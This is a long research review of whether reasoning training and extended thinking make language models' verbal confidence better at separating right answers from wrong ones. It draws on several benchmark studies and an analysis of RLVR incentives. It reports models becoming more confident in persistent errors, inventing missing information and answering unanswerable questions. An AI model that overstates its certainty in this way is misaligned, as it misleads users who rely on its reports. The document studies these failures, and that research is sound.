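R1 answered 64 of those 135 questions correctly. On the 71 that both models got wrong, R1's confidence was only 1.8 points lower on average, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.28). Cacioli therefore attributes the change to R1 getting some of the questions right, not to it recognizing its errors better.

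That label needs some qualification, because R1 also got 48 questions wrong that V3.2 had answered correctly, so it made only 16 fewer errors overall. In the Gemma comparison, which Cacioli interprets the same way, the newer model corrected 265 errors and made 32 new ones. Removing errors can explain much of the rise in AUROC there, but less of the change between V3.2 and R1.

The two explanations are also hard to tell apart in the DeepSeek family. From V3.1 to V3.2, confidence on the remaining errors fell by 2.0 points, which Cacioli calls a weak gain in monitoring. The fall from V3.2 to R1 was almost the same size, but it varied too much from question to question to be statistically significant. R1's confidence on its 48 new errors was still fairly high, averaging 84.6.

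The Atlas has no such comparison for the Qwen pair, where it would be more useful because the gain in AUROC is clearer. Thinking made fewer than half as many errors as Instruct. In formal reasoning, where Instruct's confidence was a poor guide to correctness (an AUROC of 0.585), errors fell from 46 to 8. Many of the errors that disappeared may have been confident ones, which would raise the AUROC even if Thinking were no better at assigning low confidence to the errors it still makes. Cacioli has published the answers to individual questions, so anyone could check this without running the models again.

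### Why two pairs can't settle it

Neither pair isolates the effect of reasoning training, because R1 and V3.2 differ in other ways and Qwen Thinking also writes a reasoning trace when it answers. Cacioli now presents both comparisons only as observations. We can't predict from these results what another reasoning model would do, because there are only two pairs, and R1 and Qwen Thinking moved in opposite directions on the keep-or-withdraw probe.

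The battery results also come from a single run that nobody has repeated. R1 might withdraw fewer answers on a second run or with a slightly different prompt. The evidence that both reasoning models give informative confidence scores is stronger, because it comes from two samples of MMLU questions.

One independent researcher designed the battery, ran both studies and wrote the flawed analyses. He found the errors with the help of two reviews by Anthropic's model Claude, and published detailed corrections. These are a good reason to prefer the corrected figures to the April ones, but they are not a replication by another group.

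Cacioli hasn't yet corrected all of his papers. He has revised the Atlas, which no longer describes R1 as catastrophically inverted. In November he wrote that he would also revise the battery paper, but its text hasn't changed since April. It still includes the results from the faulty sixth track and explains R1's withdrawals as caution.

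## Does thinking before answering make confidence more or less informative?

Thinking first usually makes a model's verbal confidence somewhat better at separating right answers from wrong ones when the question has an answer. Models trained to reason are often more likely to answer questions that have none. Several studies report that thinking harms confidence reports, but they mostly measured calibration or abstention, and neither measure directly shows whether a model is less confident when it is wrong.

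### Higher AUROCs with a reasoning trace

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same families, all with about 32 billion parameters. In five comparisons, the two models were trained separately. For example, R1-Distill-Qwen belongs to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family but was trained on reasoning traces that DeepSeek-R1 generated. The sixth compared Qwen3 with its thinking mode on and off.

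Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets. TriviaQA and NonambigQA contain factual questions. The other four contain harder multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, and two of those four sets are mathematical. All the models got the same instructions to work through the question step by step, assess the answer and choose one of ten confidence labels. The non-reasoning models therefore also wrote out some working, but they usually didn't reconsider it as reasoning models typically do.

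The reasoning model had the higher AUROC in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and question set. However, the published results for two reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 with thinking on, are identical to three decimal places in all 24 figures, almost certainly because of a copying error. Without those two models, AUROC was higher with reasoning in 21 of 24 combinations, and the median gain was about 0.03.

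Yoon and colleagues also asked for confidence in words alone and as a plain number, and Qwen3's results in those two formats don't have this problem. The table shows AUROCs on NonambigQA, with the non-reasoning model first. The accuracies come from the words-only format.

| Models compared | Accuracy | AUROC, label with a range | AUROC, words only | AUROC, plain number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill-Qwen | 52% → 48% | 0.720 → 0.749 | 0.705 → 0.736 | 0.672 → 0.770 |
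| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 64% → 58% | 0.643 → 0.721 | 0.672 → 0.719 | 0.702 → 0.784 |
| EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | 51% → 46% | 0.721 → 0.743 | 0.729 → 0.768 | 0.647 → 0.796 |
| Qwen3, thinking off → on | 51% → 52% | unreliable | 0.600 → 0.710 | 0.659 → 0.725 |

AUROC rose in every usable comparison here, although the reasoning models were less accurate than their counterparts in three of the four pairs. The AUROC gains in those three pairs are therefore unlikely to come from correcting confident errors.

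The answer format also affected calibration and discrimination differently. R1-Distill's calibration error on NonambigQA was 0.380 when it gave a plain number and 0.195 when it chose a label with a range, so Yoon and colleagues consider the plain number a poor format. But the plain number was slightly better for finding errors, with an AUROC of 0.770 against 0.749.

A reasoning model's advantage can also disappear when the sampling or prompting method changes. In the main runs, each model always wrote its most probable next token, but developers often recommend random sampling for reasoning models. When Yoon and colleagues used random sampling for R1-Distill, its AUROC was 0.767 on TriviaQA and 0.716 on NonambigQA, slightly below the 0.769 and 0.720 that Qwen2.5 had scored. When EXAONE-3.5 had to give four candidate answers with a confidence for each, its AUROC on TriviaQA rose to 0.771,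 above EXAONE-Deep's 0.763.

The three combinations where the non-reasoning model did better all involved multiple-choice questions. Yoon and colleagues argue that AUROC gives non-reasoning models an unearned advantage on these questions. These models tended to give 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options, and when it wasn't, they picked the closest option and gave 85%.

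I don't find this convincing. A missing option is good evidence of a mistake, and users benefit when the model lowers its confidence in response. Using only two confidence levels doesn't inflate the AUROC either. Merging two levels turns some pairs into ties, which raises the AUROC only if answers at the higher level were correct less often than answers at the lower one. But the cue is limited because it exists only in multiple-choice tests.

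### Which parts of the trace help?

To find out when the improvement happens, Yoon and colleagues stopped models at every tenth of their reasoning traces and asked for an answer and a confidence label. They used the factual questions because accuracy on them depends little on how long a model thinks. The reasoning models' AUROCs generally rose over the course of their traces, but most of the non-reasoning models showed no clear trend.

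They then removed parts of R1-Distill's traces and asked the model for a new answer and confidence. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 produced two of the edited versions. In one, it removed hedging phrases such as "I think" and "maybe". In the other, it kept only the steps that led directly to the final answer, removing alternatives and backtracking.

| Trace | TriviaQA calibration error | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA calibration error | NonambigQA AUROC |
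|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| No assessment of confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| No hedging phrases | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| No alternatives or backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

The trace as a whole raised AUROC substantially, by 0.09 on one set and 0.13 on the other. Without it, R1-Distill did worse than Qwen2.5 with its ordinary working. This suggests that R1-Distill's training didn't improve its confidence reports independently of the trace. But a model trained to think at length may behave oddly when it has to answer at once, so the comparison may understate what it learned.

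Yoon and colleagues conclude that exploring alternatives and backtracking matters most, which is clear for calibration but much less clear for discrimination. GPT-4.1 edited only the part of the trace before the confidence assessment, so the fairer baseline is probably the trace without that assessment. Compared with that baseline, removing alternatives and backtracking lowered AUROC from 0.763 to 0.734 on TriviaQA but raised it from 0.718 to 0.728 on NonambigQA.

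Removing the hedging phrases made the model more overconfident, yet its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better. On TriviaQA, almost all its confidence reports were then either 95% or 65%, and its answers were mostly right at 95% and mostly wrong at 65%. One possible explanation is that R1-Distill hedges habitually, even when it is right, so its hedges lower its average confidence without marking the errors. Another is that GPT-4.1, which can answer many trivia questions itself, stated true claims more firmly than false ones when it rewrote the reasoning traces. Yoon and colleagues checked 100 rewritten traces for leftover hedges and faithfulness to the originals, but a slight bias of this kind would be hard to see.

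A model may not need reasoning training to benefit from a longer trace. Yoon and colleagues showed three non-reasoning models three examples of R1-Distill's thinking and asked them to work in the same way. Compared with the ordinary prompt, AUROC rose in five of the six combinations of model and question set. GLM-4's AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.675 to 0.796, while Qwen2.5's on NonambigQA fell from 0.720 to 0.696. GLM-4's gain is larger when measured from the 0.631 it scored with a two-step prompt, but that prompt had lowered the models' AUROCs.

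Yoon and colleagues made reasoning models think longer by adding "Wait," to the end of a finished trace, but this didn't reliably improve calibration further.

### More effort and more confidence in wrong answers

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The five question sets included SimpleQA and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

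On average, more reasoning effort improved both accuracy and calibration. On GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8% from low to high effort, and calibration error fell by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, however, accuracy rose only slightly, and calibration error rose by more than accuracy did.

The better calibration on GPQA may simply reflect the models' higher accuracy, as it probably did for Qwen 3 235B on MMLU-Pro, so it doesn't mean that their confidence became more informative. If the models were overconfident at every confidence level and the reported changes in accuracy and calibration error are in percentage points, their average confidence must have risen by about five points. If it had stayed the same, calibration error would have fallen by as much as accuracy rose.

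The best evidence for a warning about extra thinking comes from questions that models got wrong at all three effort levels. On these, calibration error rose by seven percentage points for o3-mini and two for Claude. Since accuracy on these questions is zero, calibration error equals average confidence, so both models became more confident in their wrong answers. The questions were the same at each level, so the rise can't come from a change in which questions the models missed.

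This still doesn't show that discrimination got worse, because confidence may have risen on right answers too. If average confidence rose from 75 to 82 on wrong answers and from 80 to 95 on right ones, the model would be more overconfident about its errors, but its confidence would separate them from right answers better. If confidence on right answers had instead stayed at 95, the same rise on wrong answers would make errors harder to find. Mei and colleagues report that highly confident answers became more common overall, which fits either possibility. We would need the change in confidence on right answers, or an AUROC for each effort level, to decide between them.

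They argue that extra thinking reinforces a mistaken line of reasoning. But the effect also depends on what the model thinks about. In another experiment, a second session read the first session's trace, looked for flaws and gave a new confidence. This critical review improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident.

### Overrating the evidence for climate claims

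*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) reports the most dramatic effect of a longer thinking budget, but it tested how well a model could guess experts' confidence, not how well the model's own confidence tracked its errors. Scientists on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) label many statements in their reports with low, medium, high or very high confidence, depending on the evidence and how far experts agree. Lacombe and colleagues hid the labels of 300 statements and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to guess them.

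They scored the labels from 0 for low to 3 for very high and compared the model's average with the panel's. By this measure, Gemini was 6% overconfident with no thinking and 21.3% overconfident with a thinking budget of 384 tokens. On a second task, which asked how firmly experts had classified substances and other exposures as causes of cancer, its overconfidence rose from 15.6% with no thinking to 35.6% with a budget of 320 tokens.

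In this study, "overconfident" means that Gemini rated the evidence for a claim as stronger than the experts did. The term doesn't describe Gemini's confidence in its own labels, which Lacombe and colleagues never asked it to report. Gemini could have answered "very high" for a statement the experts labelled "medium" and, if asked, reported low confidence in that answer.

Gemini's accuracy also varied with its thinking budget. It matched 41.7% of the IPCC labels without thinking, peaked at 45.0% with a small budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. With 300 statements, each percentage has a margin of error of between five and six points, so the early gain could be chance, though the later fall is less likely to be. Lacombe and colleagues have good evidence that a little more thinking made Gemini overstate how certain the science is. That matters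 to anyone who asks a model how well established a claim is, but we can learn little from it about whether the model can recognise its own mistakes.

### Questions with no answer

Some questions have no definite answer, and the right response is to say so. For example, a dog's owner might ask how much of a drug to give when the prescribed dose is 5 mg per kilogram of body weight, without saying what the dog weighs. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions in 20 datasets, including questions with missing information, false premises and answers that nobody knows. Its main measure is abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions to which a model gives no definite answer.

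AbstentionBench compared two reasoning models with the non-reasoning models they were built from, pairing R1-Distill-Llama-70B with Llama 3.3 70B and s1.1-32B with Qwen2.5-32B. Both reasoning models were trained on reasoning traces written by other models. Their abstention recall was 24% lower on average than that of the original models. It also fell on mathematics and science questions, even though s1.1 had become more accurate on the answerable ones. The reasoning models often invented the missing information and then solved the problem.

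A measure that also accounts for needless abstentions fell too, so any reduction in them did not make up for this. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because a small Llama model labeled which responses were abstentions, and its labels matched human ones 88% of the time.

Kirichenko and colleagues also varied s1.1's thinking budget from 512 to 4,096 tokens. Accuracy rose with the budget, but abstention recall didn't improve on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another. R1-Distill showed the same trend, but the results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

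One of their experiments comes closer to isolating the effect of RLVR than the DeepSeek and Qwen pairs do. It used the Tülu 3 models, whose developers released a version after each stage of training. Abstention improved on most kinds of question as the models learned to follow instructions and then to match human preferences. It fell after the next stage, RLVR on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check. Consecutive versions differ only in one stage of training, so this is the best evidence so far that RLVR itself changes how often a model abstains. But Tülu 3 doesn't write long reasoning traces like R1's, and the experiment measured abstention on unanswerable questions, not confidence in wrong answers.

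Detecting an error on an answerable question differs from detecting that a question is unanswerable. The question alone is enough to show that a dog's weight is missing, but detecting a misremembered date requires some sign that the model's memory is unreliable. Training could therefore improve confidence reports on ordinary questions while making the model answer unanswerable ones too often. The results for models related to Qwen2.5-32B fit this account. R1-Distill-Qwen usually had a higher AUROC than Qwen2.5 in the experiments by Yoon and colleagues, while s1.1 abstained less than Qwen2.5 on unanswerable questions.

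### A video test where thinking helps one model and hurts another

*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tested 16 vision-language models, which accept images or video as well as text, on 1,404 pairs of simulated physics problems. One version in each pair gives the model enough information to work out what happens. In the other, a wall may hide the result, the video may stop before the result is clear, or the question may have no answer. The model should answer the first and abstain on the second.

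Their score combines accuracy with a difference in abstention rates:

score = accuracy on answerable problems × (abstention rate on unanswerable problems − abstention rate on answerable problems)

The difference works like the withdrawal difference, but with unanswerable problems in place of wrong answers. Negative values count as zero. The table gives results for two pairs of models. The standard prompt didn't mention abstaining, while the guided prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient.

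| Model | Prompt | Accuracy | Abstained, unanswerable | Abstained, answerable | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | Standard | 65% | 34% | 0.9% | 0.199 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking on | Standard | 63% | 49% | 1.5% | 0.292 |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | Standard | 70% | 38% | 1.4% | 0.246 |
| Qwen3-VL Thinking | Standard | 66% | 29% | 1.4% | 0.180 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | Guided | 66% | 63% | 2.5% | 0.376 |
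| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking on | Guided | 65% | 78% | 4.3% | 0.467 |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | Guided | 71% | 66% | 2.8% | 0.441 |
| Qwen3-VL Thinking | Guided | 65% | 74% | 5.5% | 0.446 |

With the standard prompt, thinking made Gemini's confidence more informative and Qwen's less. These results are averages over three complete runs that varied little, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. In a third comparison, reducing Gemini 3.1 Pro's thinking made almost no difference (0.199 and 0.197).

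Pramono and colleagues suggest that the effect of thinking depends on how developers trained the model to reason, since a reward for fluent and committed answers could discourage abstention. The two pairs also differ in that the Gemini comparison switches thinking on in a single model, whereas Qwen3-VL's Instruct and Thinking versions were trained separately. We can't tell from two pairs whether that difference matters more than the developer.

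The guided prompt, which permitted "I don't know", removed most of Qwen3-VL Thinking's disadvantage. With it, Thinking abstained on more of the unanswerable problems than Instruct did, and the two scored almost the same. Thinking evidently could distinguish answerable from unanswerable problems about as well as Instruct, but was less likely to abstain unless the prompt allowed it. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a prompt listing situations in which to abstain helped both reasoning and non-reasoning models. Adding such an instruction may avoid much of the harm that these benchmarks measure under standard prompts.

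### Doubts in the trace that don't reach the answer

A model may write that information is missing but still give a definite answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found more expressions of uncertainty in reasoning traces than in final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't.

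Reading the trace for doubts doesn't reliably recover this information. When Kirichenko and colleagues included the traces in their scoring, the models also appeared to abstain on more of the answerable questions, especially s1.1, whose developers encouraged it to write "Wait" and criticise its own work. If a model expresses doubt on nearly every question, the doubt doesn't help a user find the ones it should have declined.

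Dropped doubts also account for only some of the failures. Pramono and colleagues examined about 100 cases per model in which the model had answered an unanswerable problem. In the thinking models, 17% to 24% of the traces contained doubt that was absent from the answer, with the highest rate in Qwen3-VL Thinking. The models usually failed by describing something that wasn't in the video, which happened in 87% to 99% of the cases across the six models examined.

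The information may be present in the model's activations even when it doesn't appear in the trace. Pramono and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a smaller Qwen3-VL model's internal activations for one kind of problem. The classifier could distinguish answerable from unanswerable problems of other kinds with an AUROC of up to 0.91. It did nearly as well on problems the model had answered wrongly. The best figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from whichever layer worked best on the test problems.

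Models' internal signal of their ordinary mistakes may be less clear than their signal of missing evidence. A classifier can detect missing evidence from how the network represents the video and the question, but in Kumaran's study of Gemma 4, a similar probe for whether a factual answer was correct reached only 0.66.

### Where the studies really disagree

The table below sets out what each comparison changed and measured. "Discrimination" here refers to right and wrong answers unless the row says otherwise.

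| Study | What changed | Questions | Measure | Accuracy | Result with more thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues, five pairs | Separate training | Answerable | Calibration and discrimination | Mostly higher on hard questions, mixed on factual ones | Both usually better |
| Yoon and colleagues, Qwen3 | Mode switch | Answerable | Calibration and discrimination | About the same or slightly higher on factual questions | Discrimination better, calibration mostly better |
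| Mei and colleagues | Effort level | Answerable | Calibration | Higher on average | Better on average, but more confidence in persistent errors |
| Lacombe and colleagues | Thinking budget | Guessing experts' labels | Average difference from experts | Rose, fell, then recovered | Model overrated the evidence |
| Kirichenko and colleagues, two pairs | Separate training | Unanswerable | Abstention | Higher for s1.1 on answerable mathematics and science | Less abstention |
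| Kirichenko and colleagues, s1.1 | Thinking budget | Unanswerable | Abstention | Higher on answerable questions | The same or less abstention |
| Pramono and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mode switch | Both | Discrimination between answerable and unanswerable | Almost unchanged | Better |
| Pramono and colleagues, Qwen3-VL | Separate training | Both | Discrimination between answerable and unanswerable | Lower | Worse, but about equal with a guided prompt |

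Most of the apparent conflict arises because the studies measured different things. Lacombe and colleagues measured agreement with climate scientists, which doesn't show whether a model detects its errors, so their results don't contradict those of Yoon and colleagues. Kirichenko and colleagues' results concern questions with no right answer, so they are also compatible with higher AUROCs. Mei and colleagues found better calibration on average, as Yoon and colleagues did, and their finding about persistent errors doesn't show whether discrimination changed.

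Results for Qwen3 still conflict. Yoon and colleagues found that turning thinking on substantially raised AUROC in the 32-billion-parameter version. Kumaran also used ten confidence labels but found almost no change in the 235-billion-parameter version. Model size probably doesn't explain the difference, because Yoon and colleagues saw larger gains in calibration from bigger models. But Kumaran's questions offered answer options, and he asked for confidence in a separate step. Either difference could matter, and running both procedures on the same model and questions would show which one does.

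It is also unclear whether a lot of thinking makes confidence more informative than a little does. Mei and colleagues varied effort on ordinary questions but measured calibration, while Yoon and colleagues measured discrimination but mainly compared thinking on with thinking off. The answers Mei and colleagues collected would be enough to calculate discrimination (AUROC) at each effort level, but their models date from early 2025, so a result for current models would need new data.

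The effect of reasoning training itself is the hardest to isolate. Switching thinking on improved discrimination in Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Separate reasoning training often improved discrimination on answerable questions, including for Qwen3 Next 80B on MMLU, but made several models less willing to abstain. One possible explanation is that writing a reasoning trace gives a model useful evidence about its answer, while the training that teaches it to write the trace also encourages it to commit to an answer. The Tülu 3 result fits this explanation but covers only abstention. A direct test would compare the AUROCs of Tülu 3's confidence reports from just before and just after RLVR on the same answerable questions.

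## Why would rewarding only correct answers weaken the signal?

When training rewards only correct answers, a model earns nothing for expressing doubt and isn't penalized for a wrong guess. This encourages guessing over abstaining, and in experiments models do abstain less after such training. The effect on their confidence scores is harder to predict because the reward doesn't depend on those scores.

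### A guess can only help

In the basic form of RLVR, a correct final answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. Let p be the chance that the model's answer is right. Then

expected reward for answering = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

expected reward for abstaining = 0

If only correct answers earn reward, answering is better than abstaining whenever p, the model's chance of being right, is above zero. A blind guess among four options earns 0.25 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. If abstaining earned some credit, the model would do better to abstain whenever p was below that credit.

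In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common RLVR method, the model attempts each problem several times. Each attempt gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose that of eight attempts, one is right, five are wrong and two are abstentions. The right attempt has an advantage of about +2.65 and each of the others has about −0.38, so training discourages each abstention as much as each wrong answer. If all eight attempts get no reward, every advantage is zero, so the pressure against abstaining comes from problems where a guess sometimes succeeds.

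Suppose the model adds a confidence score after its answer. The reward depends only on the answer, so it is the same whether the score is 10 or 100, and on average training doesn't directly push the score up or down. But the same network produces both the answer and the score, so training it to get more answers right can shift the scores as a side effect. If the scores stop tracking the model's errors, nothing in the reward corrects them.

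Doubt that comes before the answer, by contrast, can earn a reward if it leads the model to find and fix a mistake. Training can therefore reward a model for noticing errors it can still correct, but not for reporting the ones it can't.

If this argument is right, models should become increasingly confident in all their answers, right or wrong. Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking fits that prediction, since it kept nearly all its wrong answers on Cacioli's keep-or-withdraw probe. DeepSeek-R1 doesn't fit, because it withdrew right and wrong answers alike. A reward for correct answers can't explain that, and should have discouraged the model from declining questions.

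### Qwen3-8B before and after training

The best direct evidence comes from Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with GRPO on competition mathematics and tested it before and after. They mainly wanted to develop a method that rewards the confidence score separately from the answer, but their ordinary GRPO run is close to a clean test of RLVR. They left Qwen3-8B's existing thinking mode off, so the run shows the effect of further RLVR on a model that writes fairly short solutions.

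During training, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. A measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

Ma and colleagues don't say which kind of confidence these figures describe, but it is probably log-probability confidence. They attribute the overconfidence figures to AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, but in their main results the same two numbers are averages for log-probability confidence over five mathematics tests. The figures there for AIME 2024 alone are 0.431 and 0.505.

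This log-probability confidence covers the whole response, including the working. The formula multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in the response, but a 1,000-token solution would then need an average probability of 0.99998 per token to score 0.98. The reported scores are probably averages over the tokens instead. If so, the rise in confidence means the model's wording became more predictable, which isn't the same as the model reporting more confidence in its answer.

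They also asked the model for verbal confidence and measured discrimination. The table gives averages over the five mathematics tests.

| Measure | Log-probability, before → after | Verbal confidence, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% → 60.4% | 46.4% → 57.4% |
| Calibration error | 0.311 → 0.263 | 0.435 → 0.372 |
| Overconfidence measure | 0.312 → 0.362 | 0.426 → 0.363 |
| AUROC | 0.776 → 0.749 | 0.609 → 0.532 |

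Two of these averages differ from the published ones. Ma and colleagues give 0.796 for the first AUROC and 0.248 for the second calibration error, but neither figure is consistent with their results for the individual tests.

The table gives little support for their conclusion that RLVR damages calibration. Calibration error fell for both verbal and log-probability confidence, and verbal overconfidence fell too. Only the overconfidence measure for log-probability got worse. That measure is supposed to count just the part of the calibration error where confidence exceeds accuracy, so it shouldn't be larger than the total calibration error, but here it is. Apparently they averaged over only the answers in the overconfident bins, so the measure can rise even if fewer answers are overconfident.

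The fall in discrimination is more worrying. The AUROC for verbal confidence fell on all five tests, to an average of 0.532, barely above chance. On MATH-500, the largest test, it fell from 0.566 to 0.475. That drop is a little under twice its rough standard error of 0.05, so the five falls together are stronger evidence than any one alone. The training prompts for this run didn't ask for confidence scores, so the reward can't have acted on the scores directly.

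Training on code had the opposite effect. After a separate GRPO run on programming problems, AUROC rose on all three coding tests, from 0.634 to 0.693, from 0.659 to 0.788 and from 0.802 to 0.821. Ma and colleagues don't specify the kind of confidence here either. The reward ignored confidence in both runs, so discrimination can get worse under this kind of reward but doesn't have to. The model also made fewer errors after both runs, and part of the change in AUROC may come from differences in which answers were wrong.

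They also offer a proof that RLVR must cause overconfidence, but its first step is too strong. In that step, they argue that unless training also rewards variety, the best possible model gives all its probability to a single correct response for each problem. They then conclude that the model would be just as certain on similar problems where its response is wrong. But their own appendix shows that any mixture of correct responses earns the same reward, so if a model divides its probability between two correct solutions, dropping one would not increase its reward.

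### Refusals before and after training

The prediction about abstaining has better support. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems. They then gave the models unanswerable questions, with instructions in the prompt to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know.

After training, all four models refused fewer of these questions on all three test sets. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on 600 unanswerable word problems fell from 30% to 8%. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test set, the trained model refused less than 10% of the questions. Kirichenko and colleagues saw a similar fall when Tülu 3 went through RLVR.

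Shi and colleagues also changed the incentive by replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions for which only a refusal earned the reward. With this mixture, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems instead of 8%, and its accuracy on GSM8K's school mathematics fell only from 90% to 85%. Two of the other models improved about as much, but the smallest needed a larger share of unanswerable problems. Since the rest of the training stayed the same, this is good evidence that the original reward had caused the models to refuse so rarely.

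However, a model trained this way still has no reason to admit that it may be wrong about an ordinary question. Let u be the chance that a question is unanswerable and p the chance that the model's answer is right if it isn't. Refusing earns u on average, and answering earns (1 − u) × p, so refusing pays when

u > (1 − u) × p

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being right if a question is answerable. It should refuse if u, the probability that the question is unanswerable, is above about 9%. If the question is clearly answerable, u is zero and the model should still guess. The new reward therefore teaches a model to recognise unanswerable questions, which isn't the same as recognising its own errors.

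The retrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may not be able to tell answerable from unanswerable questions outside mathematics. It refused 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, which Shi and colleagues interpret as knowledge of its own limits. But they report no results on answerable factual questions, and a model that refused everything except mathematics would have done at least as well.

### Can a model's own argument persuade it?

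The incentive acts during training, but the signal could also weaken while the model is answering. When a reasoning model rates an answer, its context usually includes its own reasoning trace. If the trace ends with a tidy argument for the answer, the model may treat it as evidence that the answer is right, even though the model generated the argument itself.

A finished argument is good evidence only if the model writes such arguments more often for right answers than for wrong ones. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that it justifies:

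odds after the trace = odds before × P(such a trace if right) / P(such a trace if wrong)

If a model argues just as well for its wrong answers as for its right ones, its argument is no evidence that an answer is right and shouldn't change its confidence. A model persuades itself when its confidence rises as though the argument were much stronger evidence than it is. Suppose two answers deserve 60% and 80% confidence, and the model multiplies the odds of both by 50. Its confidence becomes 98.7% and 99.5%. The second answer still ranks higher, but a model that reports confidence in multiples of five will report 100% for both, so its reports no longer show which answer is more likely to be right.

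Earlier results are mixed. Mei and colleagues found that more reasoning effort made two models more confident in answers that stayed wrong, as this account predicts. But when Yoon and colleagues removed R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning trace, the model's AUROC fell, so on balance the trace had made its confidence more informative.

*On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026), a study of when models stop reasoning, comes closer to a test. It examined three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters. In 84% to 89% of their traces, the models proposed only one distinct answer, but they proposed it about five to nine times on average. Checks that so rarely change the answer may add little evidence, so if a model's confidence rose after each one, it could become more confident through repetition alone.

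Cheng and colleagues then edited the traces at points where a model had proposed an answer and was about to reconsider it, adding a sentence that stated the answer confidently. The models became more likely to stop reasoning soon afterwards, by 16%, 27% and 44%. A neutral sentence containing the answer had a smaller effect, of 6%, 18% and 24%. So the models respond to confident wording in their own traces, but the experiment didn't measure whether they became surer of wrong answers.

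In a fuller test, researchers would collect right and wrong solutions from a model before and after RLVR, then have both versions rate all of them. If the trained version gives higher ratings regardless of which version produced the solution, training has changed how the model rates. If both versions give higher ratings to the trained version's wrong solutions, its arguments have become more persuasive. Having both versions also rate answers when shown only the question and answer would show how much of their confidence comes from the argument. Qwen3-8B would be a good candidate because it wrote out its working before giving a confidence score, and either cause could explain the fall in its AUROC.

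### Is the information lost or only unexpressed?

A confidence report may be uninformative because the model has no usable information about its errors, or because the information doesn't reach the report. In Qwen3-8B, some of it clearly doesn't. After GRPO, the model's token probabilities still had an AUROC of 0.749 on mathematics, compared with 0.532 for its verbal confidence. GRPO widened the gap between the two from 0.17 to 0.22.

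Researchers can also look for the information in a model's hidden states. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split reasoning traces into sections that each ended with an answer. They then trained probes on the hidden state at the end of each section to predict whether its answer was right. On mathematics and logic problems, the probes' AUROCs were mostly above 0.7, and the best was above 0.9. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the AUROC on MATH was 0.84.

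Five of the six models learned to reason by imitating R1's traces, while the sixth, QwQ-32B, went through reinforcement learning. Probes could still decode correctness after either kind of training.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on long traces strengthens this information, because a probe did much worse on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which doesn't reason at length, than on R1-Distill-Llama-8B. But the probe for the instruct model may have done worse just because it had less training data. It had one example per problem, at most 1,000 in all, while the probe for R1-Distill-Llama-8B had more than 6,000 because each of that model's traces contained several answers.

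The probes may also detect hard questions instead of wrong answers. Most traces in the study by Cheng and colleagues contained only one distinct answer. If that is typical, right and wrong answers come mainly from different questions, and a probe could do well by detecting the hard ones. In one test, a probe predicted whether R1-Distill-Llama-8B's next answer would be right. Its accuracy was about 65% after a tenth of a section and 79% at the end. Difficulty could explain much of the early success. The later improvement suggests the hidden states also contain information about the particular answer.

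Probes didn't always transfer to another subject. One that Zhang and colleagues trained on school mathematics had an AUROC of only 0.56 on logic problems, though one trained on logic reached 0.81 on AIME. In a larger comparison, *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) tested more than ten methods on 347,496 traces from six reasoning models, with questions in medicine, finance, law, mathematics and general reasoning. The best method had an AUROC of only 0.672, and more complex methods didn't reliably beat simpler ones. That is no better than many models' verbal confidence on MMLU, though the questions are different. There may be less hidden information to recover than the results on mathematics suggest.

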